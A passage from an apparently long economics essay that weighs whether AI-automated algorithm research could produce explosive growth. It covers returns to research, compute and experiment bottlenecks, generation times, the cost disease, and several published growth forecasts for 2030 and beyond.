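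It is much less convincing as a prediction about the world. The seven-year date is right only if the same equations hold through a 100-trillion-fold gain in efficiency, whereas the actual gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold. A training run that now costs $100 million would then cost a ten-thousandth of a cent. No evidence about the returns to research covers anything close to that range. The first three years deserve more attention because they depend on a much smaller extrapolation. Efficiency would rise 460-fold in that time, compared with 27-fold without the acceleration.

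The simulation, like the condition, also has no bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that automating further tasks fast enough can make up for bottlenecks.

Another weakness is that the simulation uses investment shares of 0.41 and 0.25, which add up to two thirds of output, whereas the United States invests roughly a fifth. These shares don't affect the condition, which depends only on automated shares, returns to research and the labour share. But they do affect how many chips and machines the economy builds, and therefore the date.

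### How good are the returns to research?

Using an r of 0.32 for traditional ideas again counts some progress twice, because the estimate comes from data that include gains from software and hardware. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort has no effect on US productivity. They add that anyone relying on 0.32 needs reasons from outside those data to believe that research drives productivity.

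The value of r hardly matters for the explosion condition, because traditional ideas contribute so little to it. With an r of 0.25, the threshold for equal automation in all sectors rises from 13.3% to 13.5%. Even if r were zero, so that traditional research achieved nothing, the threshold would be only 14.3%. Traditional ideas would matter far more for predicting when medicine or farming would benefit.

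The r of 1 for algorithms matters more. Davidson and colleagues round it up from the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess. The next table shows the effect of different values. The last column uses the simple version of the simulation, with spending on computing held constant.

| r for algorithms | Automation needed in all sectors | Automation needed in algorithms and hardware | Automation needed elsewhere if AI does all algorithm research | Time to infinity |
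| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 13.8% | 17.5% | 4.6% | Never |
| 0.83 | 13.6% | 17.2% | 2.6% | About 40 years |
| 1 | 13.3% | 16.7% | Any | About 7 years |
| 1.5 | 12.4% | 15.4% | None | About 2 years |

When AI does an equal share of the work everywhere, r for algorithms barely affects the threshold, because hardware dominates the sum, but it strongly affects the date of the explosion. Using the chess estimate without rounding it up moves the explosion from about 7 years away to about 40, or from 5 to 20 if spending on computing rises with output. The chess data therefore don't support the six-year figure.

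If r is 0.7, the published scenario is still barely explosive, because the sum is 1.03 instead of 1.33, and it falls below 1 without the loop through output. Progress would still be fast. After ten years in the simple version, algorithms would be improving by 82% a year and hardware by 34%. If research effort had stayed constant and AI had done none of the research, algorithms would be improving by only about 7% a year. So when r is near the threshold, whether growth is technically explosive makes little difference over the first decade.

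If the returns to algorithm research are 1.5, AI would have to do only 67% of that research for growth to become explosive, even without better chips or automation elsewhere.

The published scenario stops being explosive if r for algorithms is below 0.67. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so if chess were a perfect guide to AI research, there would be roughly a 15% chance that r is that low. The real uncertainty is much larger. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from below 1 to well above it, and the central estimates all fall below 1 if computing power for experiments stays fixed.

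### How long each round takes

All these equations treat feedback as continuous, so a small rise in S immediately makes every AI researcher slightly more productive. In practice, a company has to finish designing and training a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether growth can reach infinity.

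In Solomonoff's model, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the computers are only 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year.

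Ord proves a general version of this. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the improvements add up to more than any limit. If every generation takes the same time, even a system that improves by the square of its current ability in each one never reaches infinity, although its growth keeps accelerating. But adding the same small amount in each generation is enough if the generation times shrink fast enough.

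This is a serious objection to the word "singularity" but a weaker one to the explosion condition. When the sum is above 1, each round still brings a larger percentage gain than the last, so growth still accelerates, but the acceleration ends differently. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, settle into much faster exponential growth once the rounds could get no shorter, and then slow as the technology approached its limits.

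Long generation times affect hardware most. In Ord's examples, a generation takes seconds for improvements to the software around a model, months for improvements to how companies train one, and decades for replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. AI might shorten all of these, but hardware has both the highest r and some of the longest generation times. Over ten years, those generation times could easily matter more than the difference between an r of 5 and an r of 2. Some improvements to chips, such as better designs for existing factories, take much less time, so the hardware loop could have some effect sooner.

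An observer could not tell from rising growth rates alone that an explosion had begun. If AI ability grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and kept following that pattern, it would never reach infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds chance to the idea production function because the usual version gives a single date for the singularity, without showing how uncertain that date is or how soon anyone could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

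A growth forecast can closely fit a long run of past data and still fail if the feedback behind the growth changes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of explosive growth to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the date has now passed.

Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Unlike estimates of r, those figures would show directly whether the rounds were getting shorter.

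## What can hold back research on algorithms

In the simulation that reaches infinity within six years, AI labour can make up for any shortage of people. In a real laboratory, a million AI programmers might soon have to wait for the few people who can judge which ideas are worth testing. They might also have to wait for computers to run the tests, because building another data centre costs far more than copying a program.

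### When AI can do only some of the tasks

Davidson and colleagues allow for a shortage of people in the final section of their paper. The key number is the elasticity of research labour to AI labour, meaning the percentage rise in total research labour when AI labour rises by 1%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, as in the explosion condition, the elasticity of research labour equals the automated share f, however much AI labour there is. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the elasticity of research labour falls as AI labour grows, because the extra labour goes to tasks that already have plenty.

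Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and AI labour is as productive as human labour on the tasks AI can do. Let x be AI labour divided by human labour. The task model of Aghion and colleagues then gives:

research labour = 1 / (f²/x + (1 − f)²)

elasticity to AI labour = f² / (f² + (1 − f)² × x)

Research labour equals 1 when people work without AI. If AI can do half the tasks, the results are:

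| AI labour as a multiple of human labour | Elasticity to AI labour | Research labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.96 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4 |

A hundredfold increase in AI labour almost doubles research labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, it would raise research labour tenfold. The ceiling is 4 because half the steps take no time, and the other half go twice as fast with twice as many people working on each.

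In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the task model, calculates similar ceilings for a fixed research budget. With the same elasticity of 0.5 and a third of spending going to machines, infinitely productive machines would speed up research only 2.25-fold. If AI could account for only half of those machines, because the rest are things like microscopes and buildings, the limit would be 1.44-fold.

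The limits rise steeply when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If infinitely good machines took over a quarter of those tasks, research could speed up by at most fourfold, and if they took over 90%, the limit would be 225-fold. Benjamin Jones expects much more from AI in software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development, where much of the work is running experiments.

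### How fast automation has to spread

Automation can make up for the falling elasticity if it spreads fast enough. To hold the elasticity at 0.5 in the example, AI has to do 76% of the tasks by the time AI labour is 10 times human labour, 91% at 100 times and 97% at 1,000 times. With this automation, research labour at 100 times is about 60 instead of 4. Once people do only a small share of the tasks, that share has to halve each time AI labour quadruples. More generally, when AI labour rises by 1%, the share has to fall by (1 − the elasticity of substitution)%.

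In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli asks whether automation is spreading fast enough and objects to models that count research labour as a single quantity. Under such models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, better algorithms have to both supply more AI labour from the same computers and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Otherwise, either people remain the bottleneck or a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Progress accelerates by itself only if the returns to research are above 1 for each effect, measured separately.

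For the supply of AI labour, Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for automation starts from a measure by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work, and attributes 46% of the growth to better software rather than more computing power. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the estimated returns for automation are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

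Both returns are above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the supply of AI labour is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the simulations only reflect how widely the published estimates differ.

The estimate for automation is probably too high. Taken literally, it implies that the work only people can do has been shrinking by 92% a year, which would leave about a two-thousandth of it after three years. That is hard to reconcile with how badly Kirgis and colleagues' agents designed their research. Nobody can time a person on "find a good question", so METR's tasks may leave out the work that is hardest to automate. But there is room for error, because the human share would need to shrink by only a little under 30% a year, and on Tadepalli's figures better software alone would shrink it by 69%.

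### Can researchers replace experiments?

Research on algorithms might stall if AI multiplied the number of researchers without adding computers for experiments. Tadepalli's model counts only the computers that run AI workers, not those used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

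Researchers can replace some experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run, but an idea may be worth little until someone has tested it at scale. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* describes general agreement that researchers and experiments are complements, meaning that each is worth much less without the other, but disagreement about how strong this relationship is. There was little evidence behind these views. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, a research group, as saying that it knew of no good estimate for AI research and so looked to other industries, such as manufacturing.

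Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first direct estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each company's mix of the two changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% fall in the relative price of computing leads a company to use more than 1% more of it per employee, the elasticity is above 1, and computing can largely replace people.

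Their estimate was 2.58. When they replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models, the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, so this is effectively zero. At zero, an extra researcher would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results conflict because computing got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing halves but the leading models need ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Over the period studied, wages fell as a share of the companies' spending. If research depends on computing power, the companies shifted their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that it can replace people. If research depends on full-size experiments, they shifted towards something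 that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

So the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the leading models, and the data are too weak to settle that. Whitfill and Wu had one report on how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

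The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either, because it drops to 0.89 when adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the true price of computing has fallen faster than the price of chips. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, where their model's condition for explosive growth changes. Above 1, λ only has to exceed β once AI can fully replace researchers, as before, while below 1, β has to be negative.

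That second condition seems too strict. If doubling S lets the same computers run twice as many AI workers and twice as many experiments, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity is, and λ again only has to exceed β. This argument fails if experiments have to match the leading models and companies use every gain in efficiency to make those models more powerful. But a company short of chips could pause this and work on making a model of fixed ability that needs less compute.

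*TasteVal* (2026) provides some direct evidence that thinking can replace experiments. It had Claude Opus 5.0 act as a researcher at four levels of effort. At the highest level, the model had to write at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. The more the model thought, the more it got out of the same computing power for experiments. This is evidence against an elasticity of zero, at least over this range.

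Adding AI labour can also stop helping quite soon. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study of the nanoGPT speedrun in which AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but made almost no further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, so the exact point where they stalled is unreliable.

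### How much of the budget goes on computers

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021. They compared models from the same period to estimate how much performance rose with computing power and with the team's skill, which they inferred from publication records. Their estimates imply that a company dividing its budget optimally would spend 29% to 44% of it on computing. In most other American science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than 20% of spending.

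They also estimated an elasticity of substitution very close to 1. However, their method approximates the equation around an elasticity of 1, so it would be poor at detecting a value near zero. Computer vision models were also much cheaper to train than today's leading language models.

With an elasticity of 1, the share of spending on computing shows how much a fixed supply of computers would hold back research. The table gives the effect of doubling the number of researchers, human or AI, without adding any computers. The last column assumes that AI does all the researchers' work:

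| Share of research spending on computing | Rise in research effort | r needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29% | 64% | 1.4 |
| 44% | 47% | 1.8 |
| 67% | 26% | 3 |

The last row uses the share that *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes for AI companies. Most estimates of r for algorithms are far below 3. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that those estimates come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and that r would be lower if computing power stopped growing.

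Research that relies on computing slows down when chips are scarce, but a company can buy chips much faster than it can train researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore expect research that uses more computing to progress faster in the long run.

### From algorithms to capability and back

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose an elasticity. They start from a loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable AI system from the same training computation, and the more capable system helps find the next algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

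r × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

Capability here means a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. One unit of algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by e (about 2.7) and adds about 6.5 points to the score. If r is 1, each one-point gain has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

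Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point if it compounds evenly. To reach 15% per point, the total gain would have had to be about tenfold.

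Even 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own impression and comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Engineering is also only part of research.

A later METR assessment of Anthropic suggests the same. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in the last year as they would previously have risen in two, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI's help with writing code. By that estimate, AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast, well short of fourfold. METR stressed that the estimate was uncertain, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic, which commissioned the report, had the most useful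 evidence redacted.

But the recent gain per point can be much higher than the average over 16 points. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

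The threshold is just as uncertain as the gain, because it depends on r:

| r for algorithms | Gain in research effort needed per point |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.83 (the chess estimate) | 19% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 8% |

If AI efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Ho believes, r is about 2 and a gain of 9% would be enough. But r could also be below 1, because research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would mean that each unit of it is achieving less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

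The 6.5-point estimate could also be wrong, because it is based on the effect of more training computation and assumes that better algorithms have the same effect. If new algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, as the transformer did, a company with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because companies kept building bigger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that suit small runs instead.

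### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some algorithms much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up and then stalls. Suppose training a model takes two processes, and the total computing cost is the sum of the two. If S₁ and S₂ are the efficiencies of the processes, overall efficiency is given by:

1/S = 1/S₁ + 1/S₂

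Say that each process costs $50 million at the start and AI improves only one of them:

| Improvement in one process | Total cost | Overall gain in efficiency | Share of cost AI can still reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100 million | None | 50% |
| 2-fold | $75 million | 1.33-fold | 33% |
| 10-fold | $55 million | 1.82-fold | 9% |
| 100-fold | $50.5 million | 1.98-fold | 1% |
| Unlimited | $50 million | 2-fold | 0% |

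If AI can improve only the processes that make up half the initial cost, overall efficiency can at most double, however good AI becomes at improving them. The limit would be tenfold if those processes made up 90% of the cost, and 1.11-fold if they made up 10%. AlphaEvolve's work on one small piece of Gemini's training code is a real example of AI improving only part of a process.

A spurt can also end because the process has little room left for improvement, even without a proved limit like the one for matrix multiplication. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can at best become twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where testing takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs.

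Companies can partly offset the stall by moving their researchers to the process that AI can't improve. In the example, once AI has made one process ten times as efficient, the other accounts for 91% of the cost. Doubling the efficiency of that other process would cut the total cost from $55 million to $30 million, whereas another tenfold improvement by AI would save only $4.5 million.

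## What faster algorithmic progress does to total output

Making one training process a hundred times as efficient at most halves the total cost if the other process doesn't improve. Much the same arithmetic applies to an economy in which algorithms improve quickly and most other things improve slowly.

### A small share that gets smaller

A sector's direct contribution to growth is its share of total output multiplied by its own growth rate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put software at about 2% of US output. If software output grew 10% a year, it would add 0.2 percentage points to economic growth. If it tripled every year, as the efficiency of AI roughly does, it would at first add 2.2 points, about doubling US economic growth.

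But the share would shrink. When something gets cheaper people buy more of it, though often not enough to keep their spending the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the relative price of software has to fall by three quarters before people use twice as much of it, so doubling the amount of software halves its share of spending. If the output of everything else stays the same, the results are:

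| Increase in software output | Gain in total output | Software's share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 2% |
| 2-fold | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10-fold | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 100-fold | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | 0% |

If software output tripled every year, it would add 1.35% to total output in the first year, 0.45% in the second and 0.15% in the third. The cumulative gain would never exceed about 2%, however much software improved.

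Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for a sector that becomes infinitely productive. Here s is the sector's initial share of output and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution:

total output afterwards / total output before = (1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

They apply it to software and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
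| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The simulation that reaches infinity within six years uses an elasticity of 1. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, at which even infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth.

The formula leaves out the benefit of freeing the people and machines that now make software. If software took no effort to make, they could all move to other work, which would raise the total gain from 2% to about 4% with an elasticity of 0.5.

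Economists call the shrinking share of sectors with fast productivity growth the cost disease, an idea associated with William Baumol. As software and manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on services like nursing, where productivity rises slowly. Growth in the whole economy then depends increasingly on these slower sectors.

Computers seem to fit this pattern. Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. In US private business, computers' share of income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%.

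The share fell surprisingly little, though. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed set of uses, a hundredfold increase in computing power would have cut it to about a hundredth of its former level. Presumably it fell less because firms kept finding new uses for computers. The 2% limit therefore applies to the work software does now, and better algorithms could raise output by more if they let software take over other work.

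### Speeding up other research

Algorithms can also raise output by making researchers in every other field more productive. Take the earlier example in which research effort grows 4% a year, β is 3.1, and λ and σ are both 1. If better algorithms suddenly double the productivity of all research on traditional ideas, total output rises above its previous path as follows:

| Years after the doubling | Gain in total output |
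| --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 15% |
| Long run | 25% |

The indirect gain passes the 2% limit on the direct gain within two years and eventually reaches about 12 times that limit. But this assumes that algorithms double the productivity of all other research, which is a demanding assumption. If experiments and buildings limited the speed-up to 1.44-fold, one of the limits Benjamin Jones calculated, the long-run gain would be 12%.

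Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it, but left output permanently higher. A microscope helps people make further discoveries. But in a model with positive β, a single improvement in research also raises growth only temporarily. Algorithms would have to keep raising other researchers' productivity to keep growth higher.

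### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti use US data to estimate how much past growth came from machines taking over more tasks. In their model, either people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. Production needs every task, so the tasks with the lowest output, which they call weak links, limit total output.

Official statistics don't measure the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry had needed for decades and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

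They combined these estimates with official figures for productivity and for the income that goes to capital and labour. They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks on which labour is most expensive. The result was that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had improved at theirs. Productivity growth then splits into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

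1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity growth. It is close to zero, so nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people.

Replacing a person with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti consider a counterfactual in which machines kept improving at their historical rate but took over no more tasks after 1950. The work machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

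In a counterfactual that freezes automation in individual industries in 1987, productivity growth is 20% lower in computers, 50% lower in software and retail, and 57% lower in motor vehicles.

I would be wary of the exact figure of 87%, a reader might say, and the checks bear that out.

If automation spread at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the machines' measured lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the loss that the method can guarantee falls to almost nothing. The loss also depends on the elasticity. It is 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% with 0.5, and the latter would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast without new uses for them. The general finding that improving a fixed set of machines yields diminishing gains is much more secure than the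 estimated size of the loss.

This means the kind of algorithmic improvement matters as well as its speed. A program that does an already automated task with a tenth of the computation raises S tenfold for that task but may hardly affect total output. A less impressive program that takes over a task people used to do may raise it much more.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which research produces ideas, ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks. Research uses a constant share of output, and λ is 1 and β is 3.

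In the first case, machines keep their historical lead over people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The loop gain is 0.95, just below the threshold for an explosion. With population growing 1% a year, economic growth approaches 19% a year in the long run, but extremely slowly. That long-run rate is also very uncertain, since a loop gain of 0.90 would give 9%.

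In the second case, all machines improve relative to people as fast as machines in the computer industry have. The loop gain is 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

With an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely good machines doing 95% of tasks would raise output only about 3.6-fold if people still had to do the other 5%. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those remaining tasks. In the first case, though, such tasks would make no visible difference for about 75 years, so growth figures from that period could not show whether they exist.

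### The objection to a single stock of ideas

Jones and Tonetti's model has one stock of ideas for the whole economy. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that the model cannot represent AI improving itself because it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. In the model, an advance in AI research speeds up the next one only by raising output, which then funds more research. A model with a separate S could include the much shorter loop in which better algorithms directly help to find more algorithms.

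The objection is right about the speed of automation. The second simulation lets machines improve faster, but the faster rate comes from the computer industry's past, so it cannot show what would happen if AI research sped itself up. But a separate S would not remove the weak links. If people still had to do 5% of tasks, infinitely good algorithms would raise output only to the same limit, whether the model had one stock of ideas or two.

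*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* also argues that companies will aim their research at the tasks that hold production back, whereas in the model new ideas improve machines across all tasks. This is a good point, because the cost disease raises spending on those tasks and therefore the reward for automating them. But that incentive existed before, and by Jones and Tonetti's measure the share of remaining tasks that firms automated each year stayed near 2% after 1950 and fell slightly after 2000. To speed up automation, AI would have to make the hard tasks easier to automate, not just more profitable to automate.

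### When AI gets better mainly at algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues describe how research on algorithms could accelerate without economic growth accelerating too. They separate narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help it do economically valuable work. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop that speeds up the research.

Suppose, as in Trammell and Korinek's example, that each doubling of S takes half as long as the one before, so that S reaches infinity within two years. Suppose also that the first doubling improves broad capabilities by 10%, the second by 5%, the third by 2.5%, and so on. Broad capabilities then grow at a steady rate of about 10% a year, or only about 21% over the two years, even as the growth rate of algorithms approaches infinity.

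In general, broad capabilities accelerate only if the growth rate of S rises faster than S's effect on them weakens. If each 1% rise in S raises the growth rate of S by 0.2%, broad capabilities accelerate only if the same rise weakens S's effect on them by less than 0.2%.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. Computers can quickly check AI's work in software, games and mathematics, but there may be too little data for AI to learn messier kinds of work as quickly. Results from autumn 2026 seem to fit this view so far. AI has settled famous mathematical problems but has had much more trouble designing open-ended research.

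A narrow acceleration could still fund itself, because an AI company whose revenue grows quickly can buy more chips even if the economy as a whole hardly changes. It might also become broad, for instance if AI found an algorithm that let models learn new jobs from very few examples. A separate algorithm sector is useful because it lets S and total output behave differently, but using the model then requires an estimate of how strongly one affects the other. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on that. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

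### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, avoid predicting how fast AI will improve. They choose three possible paths and calculate what each would do to the US economy by the start of 2030. To a first approximation, the gain in productivity is:

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per task

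In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 is the gain per task in logarithms, equivalent to a 57% rise in productivity on the task.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain in productivity per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
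| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

Productivity accounts for less than half of the extra GDP in the extreme scenario. Most of the rest comes from a 56% larger capital stock, because automated work needs computers and other equipment. The 15.4% growth rate applies while AI is spreading very rapidly. AI cannot do physical work in the model, so growth would eventually slow as AI ran out of cognitive tasks to take over.

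This model has a single stock of ideas, with no separate sector for algorithms, and AI improves at a rate the modellers choose. Korinek and colleagues say that the gains from AI improving itself are in effect "hard-coded" into the gain per task. Someone who thinks algorithms are easy to find would therefore choose the extreme scenario, but could not use the model to check whether that choice is reasonable.

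The indirect effect through research is weak here for two reasons. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so research effort rises only as much as GDP does. The stock of ideas also takes decades to respond to extra research. In the extreme scenario, the extra research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but hardly any of that increase occurs by 2030. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound.

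### Why other forecasts differ

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Their forecast depends on how capabilities turn into GDP, rather than on a separate stock of algorithms. Growth at 4.5% would still make the economy 44% larger after 15 years than growth at 2% would.

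Most forecasters expect less growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public, and the median forecast in every group was 2.5% growth a year. A Marginal Revolution blog post, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), quotes a summary in which rapid AI progress by 2030 leads to growth of 3.5% by 2050. Only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement about AI's capabilities. If so, better estimates of β for algorithms would do little to narrow the disagreement, which is mostly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

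Epoch AI's GATE model produces a much higher figure, with growth that may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth is 15.4% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI also does 30% of tasks, so the two results are closer than they first appear. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines of all kinds already do 81% of tasks in an economy that grows about 2% a year. The share of automated tasks is a poor guide to growth unless we also know how quickly it is rising and how fast firms can build the machines.

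Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give AI its own sector and estimate how large a productivity boom would justify the enormous sums that technology companies are investing. They find that it would take a 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity, with a 50% chance of another such rise in each of two years. A summary in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* puts the resulting average growth rate at 7%, up from 2%. But the sector produces output rather than knowledge, and its booms arrive by chance instead of coming from research. The forecast also depends on the companies being right about their investments.

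*The Third Great Transition* (Galor, 2026) describes the change as a move from "human-bound" to autonomous, AI-driven innovation. This divides innovation by who does it, whereas a two-sector model divides ideas by kind. Who does the research could matter more for long-run growth than a separate S. With r at 0.32, population growth of 1% a year supports idea growth of only about 0.3% a year. If AI could do all the research and its effort grew 15% a year, ideas would grow 4.8% a year without becoming any easier to find.

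| Forecast or model | Annual growth | Separate sector for algorithms? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | 2.5% | No, a survey |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 2.5% in 2075 | No, one stock of ideas |
| Moll and Imas | 4% to 5% over 10 to 15 years | No |
| Wachter and Wachter | 7% on average | AI has a production sector, but no research equation |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry pattern | Nearly 10% by 2040 | No, one stock of ideas |
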